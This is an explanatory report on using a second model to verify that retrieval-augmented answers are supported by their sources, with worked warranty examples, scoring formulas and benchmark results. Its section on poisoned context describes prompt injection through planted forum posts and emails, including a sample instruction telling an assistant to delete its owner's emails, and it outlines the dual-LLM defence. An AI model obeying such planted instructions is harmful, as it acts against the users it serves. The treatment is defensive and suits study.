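# Using a second model to check whether an answer is supported by trusted sources

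## What does it mean for an answer to be grounded, and why ask a second model?

Language models learn a lot in training, but some of it is wrong and all of it can become outdated. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, and the model uses those passages to write its answer. Customer-service assistants and search engines that write out their answers commonly work this way. In some of these systems, a second model checks whether the passages support the answer before the user sees it. That second model, or another, may also check whether the answer breaks any of the operator's rules.

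The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), whose design has two components. A retriever scores passages against the question x and keeps the K most probable, giving each passage z a probability p(z | x). A generator then produces the answer y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the question, on a retrieved passage and on the tokens already written. Training treats the right passage as unknown and sums over the candidates. In the version where a single passage underlies the whole answer, this gives

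p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_{i−1})

In the other version, each token can draw on a different passage. In both versions, the next token depends only partly on the passage. The formula doesn't require the answer to stay within the passage, and the generator also draws on what it learned in training.

Many later systems skip the joint training and paste the passages into a ready-made model's input. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, describe two ways this can go wrong. The retriever can return a passage that doesn't help with the question. It can also return a useful passage, but the generator ignores it (or picks up an irrelevant part of it) and answers from memory.

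The *generator* writes the answer from the *retrieved context*, the passages the system fetched for that question. The *verifier* judges the finished answer and writes none of it. Verifiers range from small trained classifiers to large general models working from a prompt.

### A warranty question

An invented example makes the check concrete. A customer who has bought an espresso machine asks the maker's online assistant how long the warranty lasts. The retriever returns three passages from the maker's website:

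- Passage 1, from the warranty terms: "The warranty on this machine runs for two years from the date of purchase."
- Passage 2, from the claims page: "Customers must show their receipt when they make a warranty claim."
- Passage 3, from the care guide: "The warranty does not cover damage from limescale."

The generator then writes: "Your machine has a two-year warranty from the date of purchase. Keep your receipt, because you will need it to make a claim. If you sell the machine, the warranty passes to the new owner."

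That answer contains three *claims*, each a single checkable statement. Passage 1 supports the first and passage 2 supports the second, a relation called *entailment*. The third claim is about resale, which no passage mentions, so the relation is *neutral*, meaning the passages neither support the claim nor conflict with it. If the answer had said that repairs for limescale damage were free, it would have conflicted with passage 3, a relation called *contradiction*. A verifier that works properly passes the first two claims and flags the third.

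The maker may in fact let the warranty pass to a new owner, but the verifier checks only whether these three passages support that claim, and they don't.

### Grounded, true and within policy

An answer is *grounded* when a stated set of documents supports it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a test for human annotators, called "attributable to identified sources", in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The system supplies a set of passages P along with a statement s. The statement, read at a given time, is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

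The time in that definition matters because passage 1 and a purchase date can support the statement "your machine is still under warranty" this month but not next month. The level of confidence matters because somebody has to choose it, so two careful checkers can disagree about a borderline claim if one is stricter. The statement also has to make sense by itself before anyone can test it. In the paper's example, a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, the system answers a follow-up question with "he was 25 years old". An annotator must first expand this into the full proposition, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and then look for support.

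A passage can support a claim without stating it directly. In that example, the passage gives Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), and the hearer subtracts one from the other. The same paper has a harder case, in which a passage lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* films, and the claim is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions. The definition leaves some room for judgement about how much background knowledge a checker may use.

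The definition deliberately leaves out truth. Rashkin and colleagues avoid absolute judgements of factuality. They take the source as the reference and leave its quality to a separate measure. A *true* claim matches the facts, whatever the documents contain. A *policy-compliant* answer breaks none of the rules the operator has set for the assistant, such as a ban on giving medical advice or revealing personal data.

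These three properties are independent of one another. Suppose the espresso-machine maker forbids its assistant to discuss competitors' products, and that the maker's machine has a two-year warranty while a rival's has a three-year warranty.

| Answer | Grounded? | True? | Policy-compliant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The rival machine has a one-year warranty," copied from an outdated comparison sheet in the retrieved context | Yes | No | No |
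| "The rival machine has a three-year warranty," produced from memory, with no passage behind it | No | Yes | No |
| "Your machine has a five-year warranty," with no passage behind it | No | No | Yes |

### When the passages themselves are bad

The outdated comparison sheet in the first row raises the separate question of whether the sources deserve trust. A *trusted source* is a document whose origin and integrity someone has established independently of the answer under review. The usual evidence for this is *provenance*, the recorded origin and history of a document. In the warranty example, all three passages come from pages the maker controls. If the maker also let its assistant search a public customer forum, anyone with an account could add text to the generator's input.

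*Poisoned context* is retrieved context containing text that someone has planted or altered to change the answer. The planted text can be a false fact or an instruction to the model. As an example of a false fact, suppose an outsider posts on the forum that the maker has extended the warranty on this machine to five years. The retriever picks up the post as a fourth passage, and the generator repeats the claim. If the post instead tells any AI assistant to send customers with warranty questions to a certain website, it contains a planted instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) gives the example of an email that tells an AI assistant to delete all of its owner's emails. When the owner asks for a summary of recent messages, the assistant may treat the sentence in the email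 as an order from the owner.

An out-of-date page can do the same damage as a false forum post, even if nobody intends it. There is no obvious way for a verifier to distinguish either one from an accurate page by comparing the answer with the retrieved context. The five-year answer would be grounded because the fourth passage supports it.

### How often generators stray from their sources

Even when the documents are reliable, generators add information that isn't in them. Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, runs a public leaderboard that measures how often this happens. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles, from news stories to technical manuals, and tells it to summarise each one using only the information in the passage. Vectara's own verifier model, HHEM, then scores every summary between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination,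 which here means that the summary contains something the article doesn't support. Articles that a model declines to summarise don't count against it, so the leaderboard also reports each model's answer rate.

When Vectara moved to this harder set of articles in late 2025, Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller and cheaper model than most of those, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but general progress is still a poor reason to expect the problem to go away, because the strongest reasoners of the time were not the ones that stayed closest to the source text. Rates were also higher for longer and more complex articles, the kind of text that law firms and hospitals tend to have.

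The numbers come from HHEM, a verifier that Vectara sells, so they reflect any mistakes HHEM makes. They also count whole summaries. A rate of 13.6% means that about one summary in seven fell below the threshold, but it gives little information about how much of each summary was wrong.

HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, distinguishes citing a source that doesn't exist from citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. On research questions, web search cut the first kind of error for Claude Opus 4.5 from 38.6% to 7%, and the second from 83.9% to 29.5%. Even with web search, then, a working link to a real paper is weak evidence that the paper supports the claim.

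CiteVQA, which The Decoder covers in *AI models often give the right answers*, tests whether models can cite the exact paragraph, table or figure that supports an answer drawn from long PDFs. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for the answers alone and 59 when the citation also had to be right. Some of the correct answers with wrong citations may well have come from the document, so the gap probably overstates how often the model answered from memory. But either way, someone auditing the answer can't use the citation to verify it.

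### Why a second model

Sentences that the generator took from a passage look like sentences it produced from memory. In the warranty answer, the claim about resale sounds as fluent and confident as the other two. Someone has to compare the claims with the passages, and a company that answers thousands of questions a day can't have its staff do it. A second model can, and its task is narrower than the generator's because it is given a finished claim and a few passages and only has to decide how they relate.

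Baek and colleagues built an early system of this kind, KALMV, in 2023. Its verifier is a small language model, separate from the generator, that receives the question, the retrieved passage and the answer. It chooses one of three verdicts: the passage doesn't help with the question, the answer isn't grounded in the passage, or neither problem applies. The first calls for a new search and the second for a new answer. Because the verifier needs only the generator's inputs and outputs, it also works with commercial models whose internals aren't accessible.

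The training labels captured the three options only crudely. The researchers generated them automatically from question sets with known answers. If the passage didn't contain the correct answer, they labelled the case a retrieval error. If it did, but the generator's answer shared no words with the passage, they labelled it a grounding error. An answer that misreported the passage could therefore avoid the grounding error label by sharing even one word with it. And because the retrieval error label depended on the correct answer, the verifier was learning about truth as well as support.

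*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checks support indirectly. A large model answers the question and cites its documents. A smaller model, given only the cited documents, then answers the same question. If the two answers agree closely enough, the system accepts the large model's version. If not, it keeps the parts on which they agree, adds more passages and tries again. In the warranty example, a small model given passages 1 and 2 would probably mention the two-year term and the receipt, but not resale.

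The reasoning is that a small model remembers less, so it relies more on what it reads. Hsu and colleagues tested this on models from four families, using sets of five documents that contained about 27%, 56% and 78% of the needed answers. As the documents improved, the smaller models in a family usually gained more relative to their starting performance. The full method beat earlier ones by 1.5% to 7% on average across three question-answering datasets, without extra training.

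The weak point is the measure of agreement, which counts the pairs of adjacent words that the two answers share. Changing "two" to "three" in "The warranty runs for two years from the date of purchase" changes the meaning but leaves most of the pairs the same. CaLM also depends on its passages being trustworthy. If the forum post is among the cited documents, both models will probably answer "five years", and the system will count their agreement as verification.

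### A different use of two models

Willison's "dual LLM" pattern is easy to confuse with a verifier because it also pairs two language models, but its purpose is to stop planted instructions from triggering actions. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, such as one for sending email. A quarantined model has no tools and handles all untrusted text. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the message and stores it under a variable name. The privileged model sees only that name and uses it to request a summary from the quarantined model. The controller stores the summary under a second name and displays it to the user, so instructions hidden in the email never reach the privileged model.

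Nothing compares the summary with the email, so if the quarantined model invents a sentence or planted text distorts the summary, the user still reads the result. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because of its complexity and the gaps it leaves. He later pointed readers to CaMeL (unrelated to CaLM), a Google DeepMind design that addresses a flaw in his proposal.

Unlike the privileged model, a verifier has to read untrusted text, because it compares the answer with the passages. In this respect it is more like the quarantined model. The only output Willison allows out of the quarantined side is a label from a fixed set, which ordinary software can validate before passing it on. A verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" is such a label. Planted text can't use it to pass on a new instruction, but may still influence which label the verifier outputs.

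## How does a verifier reach its verdict?

In the warranty example, the claims were already separate and each passage was one sentence long. Real answers run to several paragraphs and real passages to several pages, so checking them takes several steps. In the usual order, a verifier splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, finds the passages that bear on it, scores how well they support it, combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold. Few systems take every step, and some add one at the start. vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, describes a small classifier that first decides whether a prompt needs fact-checking, so that a request for a poem skips the other steps.

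### Splitting the answer into claims

One sentence can hold several facts, and the passages may support only some of them. Splitting the sentence lets the verifier judge each fact separately, but it requires more comparisons. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts each. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons for one biography.

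The typical error at this step is a lost condition. Suppose the assistant writes "Repairs are free for two years unless limescale caused the damage." If the splitter drops the "unless" clause, the remaining claim conflicts with passage 3, and the verifier flags a sound answer. A lost condition can also hide a mistake. If the assistant writes "You can make a claim for two years, even without a receipt", the splitter may keep only the first half, which passes although the full sentence contradicts passage 2.

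Splitting a sentence into separate facts may not make verdicts more accurate. Tang and colleagues compared verdicts on whole sentences with verdicts on the facts inside them, usually two to four per sentence. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the verifier passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Guessing scores 50%. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered their own best model's by 1.4, so they advise against the extra expense of splitting until it brings a clear gain. They tested only single sentences, so the result doesn't show that a verifier can judge a three-paragraph answer in one go. Splitting also lets an auditor see which fact failed.

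### Making each claim readable on its own

The warranty answer includes the sentence "Keep your receipt, because you will need it to make a claim." If the splitter cuts this in two, the second half reads "You will need it to make a claim", and a verifier given only those words can't determine whether "it" means the receipt or the machine. A rewriting step, which researchers call decontextualization, turns the fragment into "Customers need their receipt to make a warranty claim." If the rewriter picks the wrong noun, the verifier may give a correct verdict on a statement that isn't in the answer.

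Tang and colleagues tested this step too. They had GPT-4 rewrite the claims in seven datasets, using the preceding sentences as context, and it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. GPT-4's own accuracy as a verifier stayed the same, and the smaller models' accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. The rewriting probably didn't help because the claims and documents were already about the same subject, so the models could guess what a pronoun referred to. The researchers still expect the step to matter when software uses the claim as a search query, because a search for "you will need it" finds nothing useful.

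### Finding the evidence and scoring support

A verifier can read the whole retrieved context at once, check it passage by passage, or look for the best evidence for each claim. Reading everything at once can exceed a small model's input limit, and the model can miss a subtle contradiction in a long text. Checking passage by passage avoids both problems but requires a rule for combining the scores. *Trust but Verify* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) introduces *DAVinCI*, a system that takes the third approach. It attributes each claim to a source, then tests whether the source entails it.

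Write M(D, c) for the score, between 0 and 1, that the verifier gives to passage D as support for claim c. With passages D_1, D_2 and so on, Tang and colleagues take the highest score:

s(c) = max_j M(D_j, c)

One good passage is therefore enough to support a claim. The researchers explicitly assume that every supported claim has a single document that supports all of it. The warranty answer fits this assumption because each of its supported claims rests on one passage.

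Using the highest score from any single passage fails when the evidence is spread across several. An example is the claim "You can make a warranty claim 18 months after buying the machine, but only with your receipt." Passage 1 covers only the 18 months and passage 2 only the receipt, so the verifier might score them 0.40 and 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the system then flags a claim that the two passages together support. The remedy is to join the passages and score them as one text, M(D_1 + D_2, c), which might give 0.93. Tang and colleagues mention this option but found that none of their datasets required it. A company whose terms, claims procedure and exclusions are on three different web pages probably can't rely on one passage being enough.

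Taking the maximum score also hides disagreement between sources. If an old terms page gives the warranty as one year and the current page gives it as two, the claim "one year" scores high against the old page, and the low score against the current page has no effect. A system can prevent this by treating contradiction as a separate label that overrides support. Tang and colleagues instead merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "unsupported", because contradictions were rare in their benchmark. That label is enough to block an answer, but it doesn't show whether the generator added something or contradicted the page.

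### From claim scores to an answer score

If an answer A has claims c_1 to c_n, the two obvious ways to score it are the minimum and the mean:

S_min(A) = min_i s(c_i)

S_mean(A) = (1/n) · Σ_i s(c_i)

Here is the warranty answer with invented scores.

| Claim | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warranty lasts two years from purchase | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
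| Customers need their receipt to make a claim | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| The warranty passes to a new owner | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The mean of the last column is 0.66 and the minimum is 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer passes, including the invented sentence about resale, if it is scored by the mean, but fails if it is scored by the minimum.

The mean becomes less sensitive to a single unsupported claim as answers get longer. If nine claims score 0.95 and the resale claim still scores 0.08, the mean rises to 0.86, so enough correct detail can hide an invented claim. With the minimum, every additional claim adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, each independently. An answer made of 20 supported claims then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of being wrongly blocked. The minimum is still the better default for a guard,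 since one false sentence about a warranty can cost the customer money however accurate the rest is. The mean is more useful for comparing two generators over thousands of answers.

The threshold is often the midpoint of the scale. Tang and colleagues use 0.5 and report that most fact-checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold slightly changes few verdicts.

### RT4CHART: a full check with evidence

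The verifier in *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes through nearly all of these steps and returns the evidence along with the verdict. A general model, by default OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, splits the answer into claims and judges them. While splitting, it sees the answer but not the retrieved context, so it can't adjust the claims to fit the evidence. It has instructions to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may".

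The paper works through a question about a free trial. The retrieved context has four sentences:

- Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
- Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity before activation.
- The trial lasts 14 days.
- Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

The answer contains five claims: the policy applies to all users, verification isn't required, the trial lasts 14 days, verified new users can get one seven-day extension of the free trial, and the trial includes priority email support.

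The system cuts the context into overlapping chunks. In this example, each chunk has two sentences and shares one with its neighbour, which makes three chunks. (In the experiments, a chunk had 25 sentences, with an overlap of 10.) The judge compares every claim with every chunk and labels it entailed, contradicted or not in context. If any chunk contradicts the claim, the claim counts as contradicted. Otherwise, it counts as entailed if at least one chunk entails it. On this pass, the claims about all users and about verification count as contradicted, and the 14-day claim counts as entailed.

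The extension claim fails this pass even though the context supports it, because it draws on the first, second and fourth sentences and no chunk holds all three. RT4CHART therefore has the judge check each claim again, this time against the full context. If a chunk gave a clear signal, the prompt points to it as a hint, but the judge must still extract the evidence again. Otherwise, the judge searches without a hint. The judge now labels the extension claim as entailed and still finds no support for the email-support claim. One bad claim is enough to flag the whole answer, which is the minimum rule applied to labels instead of scores.

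Yu and colleagues tested the system on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which human annotators had marked the unsupported words. They report precision (the share of flagged answers that contain an unsupported claim), recall (the share of such answers that the system flags) and F1, which combines the two into one number between 0 and 1.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best F1 among rival systems |
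|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.424 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 | 0.724 |

Vectara's HHEM, which gives the whole answer one score, was the best rival in both rows. The 408-answer comparison makes the procedure look better than it is, because a simpler method came much closer than HHEM did. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the context and the answer in a single prompt and asked it to mark unsupported text, it reached an F1 of 0.727. Splitting, chunking and rechecking added about five points. The procedure helped more with locating the error. Measured by overlap with the words that annotators had marked, its F1 was 0.404, against 0.081 for the single prompt.

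On the 408 answers, the second pass raised recall from 0.655 to 0.718 with almost no loss of precision. On the larger set it also raised recall, but precision fell enough that F1 didn't change. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger open-weight model, raised recall to 0.98 or more on both sets, but precision on the larger one fell to 0.663, so about a third of the answers flagged there were fine. Yu and colleagues call the method robust to the choice of judge. It does keep working, but changing the judge is likely to change the balance between missed errors and false alarms.

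They also describe two recurring mistakes. The system can treat a hedged passage and a flat assertion as equivalent, and it can flag faithful answers when the passages repeat or contradict one another.

### Entailment classifiers and MiniCheck

RT4CHART gets its labels by prompting a general model, but much smaller models can supply the score M(D, c) if they are trained for it. The oldest design is the entailment classifier, which reads a passage and a claim as one input and returns a probability for each of the three relations. Training uses pairs of texts labeled with the correct relation and adjusts the model to give that relation a high probability. The verifier uses the probability of entailment as its score.

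Tang and colleagues argue that the standard entailment datasets are too simple for this job. A sentence from a language model can contain four facts, and confirming one of them may require combining two distant sentences in the document. Annotated examples of real errors are scarce, and researchers mostly need them for testing. So the team used two methods to generate training examples with GPT-4. In many of these examples, the document supports almost everything in the claim, but not all of it.

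The first starts from a claim that a person wrote. A model splits it into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact "the espresso machine has a two-year warranty", they might be "The maker gives its espresso machines the same warranty as its grinders" and "The warranty on the grinders runs for two years." GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentence pairs without stating the facts they support. That document and the claim make a supported example. For an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes a new document that omits one sentence from one pair, and a further check confirms that the remaining material doesn't support the fact in another way. The researchers also merge every possible subset of the facts into shorter claims. A document missing one of the warranty sentences doesn't support any claim that mentions the two-year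 term but still supports the others, so a verifier trained on these examples has to check each fact.

The other method starts from a real document, because documents that GPT-4 writes may not resemble the ones a verifier will be given. The researchers cut the document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence, which becomes a claim. They then delete the chunk's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 checks which facts in the claim the remaining sentences still support. They also pair the claim from one chunk with the other two chunks, which often support part of it.

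The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the team added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, choosing cases that earlier models had got wrong. It trained two models on the combined set and a third on only the 14,000. The best of the three, MiniCheck-FT5, was trained on the combined set. It has 770 million parameters and came within a point of GPT-4 on the team's benchmark. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters and 1.7 million training pairs scored almost 14 points lower, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the size of the model or dataset. MiniCheck returns only a score, so a reader who wants to know which part of a sentence failed has to split the sentence and run the check again.

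### Marking the unsupported words

A token-level detector avoids the splitting step by judging every word of the answer. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) starts from ModernBERT, which is an encoder, a model that processes text in both directions and doesn't generate any. Its input is the retrieved context, the question and the answer, joined into one sequence. During training, each answer token is labelled 0 (supported) or 1 (unsupported), while the context and question are unlabelled and used only for comparison. In use, the model gives every answer token a probability of being unsupported, and the software joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a highlighted span. On the warranty answer, a good detector would highlight "the warranty passes to the new owner".

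The labels come from the original RAGTruth annotations. In one example, the source describes the third quartile as splitting off the lowest 75% or highest 25% of the data, but the answer has "highest 75%", so annotators marked those two words. The larger of the two models has 396 million parameters, and the researchers report speeds of 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor. However, the output contains no evidence, and it can't flag a condition that the answer leaves out because there is no word to highlight.

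LettuceDetect was also trained on labels that omit many errors, which teaches it to miss the same errors. When other annotators rechecked the 408 answers that became RAGTruth++, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. These omissions are probably one reason Yu and colleagues found that LettuceDetect flagged only 23% of the bad answers in that set.

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LettuceDetect, gets exact labels by planting errors in correct answers. A language model proposes a small replacement, such as a wrong value or an invented function name. Software then makes the replacement, so the exact location of the error is known. The software discards an edit if the new text covers too much of the answer or if the invented name happens to occur in the evidence. The resulting 74,285 examples cover computer code, the output of programming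 tools and structured documents. For code, the team also had to add the definitions of functions that a correct answer mentions but the retrieved context lacks, because otherwise a verifier can't distinguish a real function it hasn't seen from an invented one. Their best detector is a small generative model that lists the unsupported spans and sorts them into contradictions, unsupported additions and fabricated references. Planted errors may be less realistic training examples because they may differ from the errors generators make unprompted.

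### Checking names and numbers

Many damaging errors sit in a single name, date or quantity. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore take every name, number and noun phrase in the answer, find the most relevant stretch of the retrieved context, and compare the two on wording, meaning and figures. The comparison of figures is the simplest. If N(s) is the set of numbers in the phrase s and N(e) the set in the evidence e, the score is

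Con(s, e) = |N(s) ∩ N(e)| / |N(s) ∪ N(e)|

When "three-year warranty" is compared with passage 1, the sets are {3} and {2}. They have nothing in common, so the score is 0. The method weights the three scores according to the type of phrase, adds them up, and subtracts a penalty if simple pattern-matching finds a conflict.

Words can also match by accident. To catch this, the method recalculates the support after small changes, such as stripping punctuation and symbols or deleting the strongest evidence, and keeps the lowest result. Deleting the strongest evidence seems to penalize facts that appear only once too heavily. In the warranty example, nothing supports the two-year term once passage 1 is deleted. The answer's risk score is that of its riskiest entity. The finished system uses these scores to prepare training data for a single model, which learns to reproduce an answer with tags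 around the unsupported entities.

A claim also states how its entities are related. For example, "The warranty covers damage from limescale" takes every noun phrase from passage 3 but reverses the relation between them. Whether the method catches this error depends on the pattern-matching, not the three scores.

### General models as judges

A large general model needs no special training to act as a verifier. It receives the claim, the passages and written instructions. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for the chatbot vendor CustomGPT.ai, set up OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this way in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026). They instruct the model to judge only from the evidence, and to mark a claim as unsupported if any important part of it is missing from the evidence, contradicted by it, wrong in its numbers or dates, too broad, or embellished. The model may output only one of two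 labels.

Changing one line of such a verifier's prompt can change its verdicts. Shortly before publication, Do Rosario and Atef noticed that the instructions for the system they were comparing with GPT-6 Astra listed wrong names as a reason to reject a claim, while the GPT-6 Astra prompt didn't. Swapped names account for many of the errors in their data, so they added the line and ran the tests again. A verifier may also fail to follow the instruction to use only the evidence, and pass a true claim that it learned in training but that no passage supports.

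Some operators want a probability as well as a label, so that they can compare it with a threshold. If the provider reveals the probabilities of individual tokens, software can compare the model's probability of writing "yes" with its probability of writing "no". OpenAI doesn't reveal these for GPT-6 Astra. Operators can instead ask the model to state a probability, but this is a different quantity and may not agree with the token probabilities.

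Li, He and Li (2026) tested both methods on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, in *Beyond Calibration*. They asked the model for the probability that a label applied to a text and, separately, for the probability that it didn't. The two should add up to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.29 with token probabilities and 0.12 with stated numbers. With token probabilities, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A verifier that used them could answer "no" to both "Is this claim supported?" and "Is this claim not supported?", so its verdict would depend on which question the programmer wrote.

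### Decision models

A new type of verifier, the decision model, became available in September 2026. It takes a question with a fixed set of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer, without any text. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) reports that TypeSafe AI announced its model Jev on 15 September. On 6 October OpenAI released a test version of a service that returns typed answers, and two days later IO+'s *Dutch AI model Metis takes on US giants in automated decisions* (2026) reported a European competitor.

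Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, gives a formal account. The caller supplies a state (here the claim and the passages), a question, and options o_1 to o_k, such as "supported" and "not supported". The model gives each option a score z_j and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_l exp(z_l / T)

The temperature, T, controls how extreme the probabilities are. With scores of 2 and −1, the first option gets a probability of 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. A decision model spreads its probability over only the given options and needs one pass, while a text generator spreads it over everything it could write, including "Yes", "Supported." and a paragraph of explanation, and needs a pass for each token. The question can ask for a choice among options, a yes or no, or a rating on a scale.

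TypeSafe has named Jev's training method, "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions", but hasn't published the model's architecture, size or training data. Laya, an open-weight counterpart, takes an input with a marker before each option and the state at the end. An encoder reads the whole sequence, and a small network turns the encoder's output at each marker into that option's score. Training rewards the model using scoring rules that make reporting the true probability the best strategy. Reporting 0.9 for verdicts that are right 70% of the time gets a lower reward than reporting 0.7. Brom points out that the finished model may not meet this training target. Brom also found that the multilingual version of Laya reads at most 1,024 tokens and cuts off the rest of the state without warning. If the missing part contained the evidence, a supported claim will look unsupported.

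According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a component that chooses among options should answer in one pass, give the same result whatever the order of the options, and be able to report that none of them applies. A verifier could then answer "none" for a garbled claim, such as one with an unresolved pronoun, instead of having to call it supported or unsupported.

Do Rosario and Atef gave Jev and GPT-6 Astra the same 495 claims, and the models' balanced accuracies were within a point of each other. Jev's probabilities are also more consistent than those Li and colleagues got from Qwen3.8-27B. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, and the sum was off by 0.06 on average. In 32 of the 480 pairs, Jev accepted both or rejected both. Its errors lean towards "yes", since its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average when the researchers asked separately about three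 labels of which exactly one could apply. In most of these tests the labels were entailment, neutral and contradiction, so a verifier that is asked only "Does the passage entail the claim?" may pass slightly more claims than one that is asked which of the three relations holds.

If a model is well calibrated, about 97 in 100 verdicts with a probability of 0.97 are right, but the probability doesn't show which three are wrong. Some products also use the name "confidence" for a number other than the probability. When the favoured option out of two has a probability of 0.90, Laya reports a confidence of 0.53, which measures how far the probabilities are from an even split on a logarithmic scale. Jev reports a confidence of 0.80 for the same probabilities. An operator who accepts verdicts with a confidence above 0.7 would accept this one from Jev and reject it from Laya.

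## How accurate are verifiers, and which errors do they miss?

Most published accuracy figures for verifiers come from LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark that combines 11 older datasets. Each item has one or more documents, a claim, and a label from human annotators showing whether the documents support the claim. The verifier gets the documents and the claim, and its verdict is correct if it matches the label. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the benchmark covers only whether the given text supports a claim, not whether a model knows the right facts from memory.

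The test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, mostly sentences that language models wrote when they summarised news and meetings or answered questions. RAGTruth contributes 16,371 claims, while WiCE, which pairs Wikipedia sentences with the sources they cite, contributes 358. The leaderboard averages balanced accuracy across the datasets without weighting them by size, so WiCE affects the final score as much as RAGTruth does.

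Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because 78% of the claims are supported. A verifier that passed every claim would score 78%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% because it would catch no unsupported claims. Averaging over datasets also affects the score. When Do Rosario and Atef tested the decision model Jev on their 495 claims, it scored 73.3% by the leaderboard's method and 79.3% with all the claims pooled. Two vendors' figures are comparable only if both vendors used the same method.

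The benchmark also supplies the evidence, which gives the verifier an advantage over a system that has to search for it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that language models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when the researchers replaced search results with evidence selected by annotators.

### The standings in November 2026

In mid-November 2026, decision models had the five highest averages on the leaderboard: Bespoke Labs' Nimble-v4-max (79.5), Cloudflare's Clef (79.0), Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev (both 78.7), and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5).

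In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a score of 79.51 for their system of the same name, just above the best published average. They founded the company that sells it and keep its code, prompts and component models secret. But they froze the system before the test began, ran the test once, and released the verdict on every claim, so anyone can check the score, though nobody else can rerun the system.

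Their 95% confidence interval, 78.47 to 80.53, covers the whole leading group, so the order within that group means very little.

Progress on this benchmark has also been slow. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured 77.4 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, then one of the two best systems on the leaderboard. The comparison is rough because they used the benchmark's validation set rather than its test set, but it suggests a gain of about two points in nearly two years. General models improved greatly over the same period. Some of the remaining errors are probably mistakes in the benchmark's labels, as evidence later in this section suggests.

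### Two verifiers with similar scores can make different errors

GauntletScore combines three models. Two commercial decision models, Readers A and B, check every claim. A general frontier model also checks the claim unless both readers rate it as supported with high confidence. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the models agree on it.

Averaged over the 11 datasets, GauntletScore passes 81.9% of supported claims and flags 77.2% of unsupported ones. Reader A by itself passes 89.1% of supported claims and flags 66.6% of unsupported ones. Their balanced accuracies are less than two points apart, but GauntletScore misses fewer unsupported claims and wrongly flags more supported ones.

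The rates also vary a lot between datasets:

| Dataset | Supported / unsupported claims | GauntletScore: kept / caught | Reader A: kept / caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 15,102 / 1,269 | 84.9% / 90.8% | 92.7% / 78.9% |
| WiCE | 111 / 247 | 71.2% / 92.7% | 88.3% / 83.4% |
| ExpertQA | 2,971 / 731 | 60.5% / 59.5% | 70.1% / 51.3% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 501 / 57 | 95.0% / 57.9% | 97.4% / 36.8% |
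| Mean of all 11 | | 81.9% / 77.2% | 89.1% / 66.6% |

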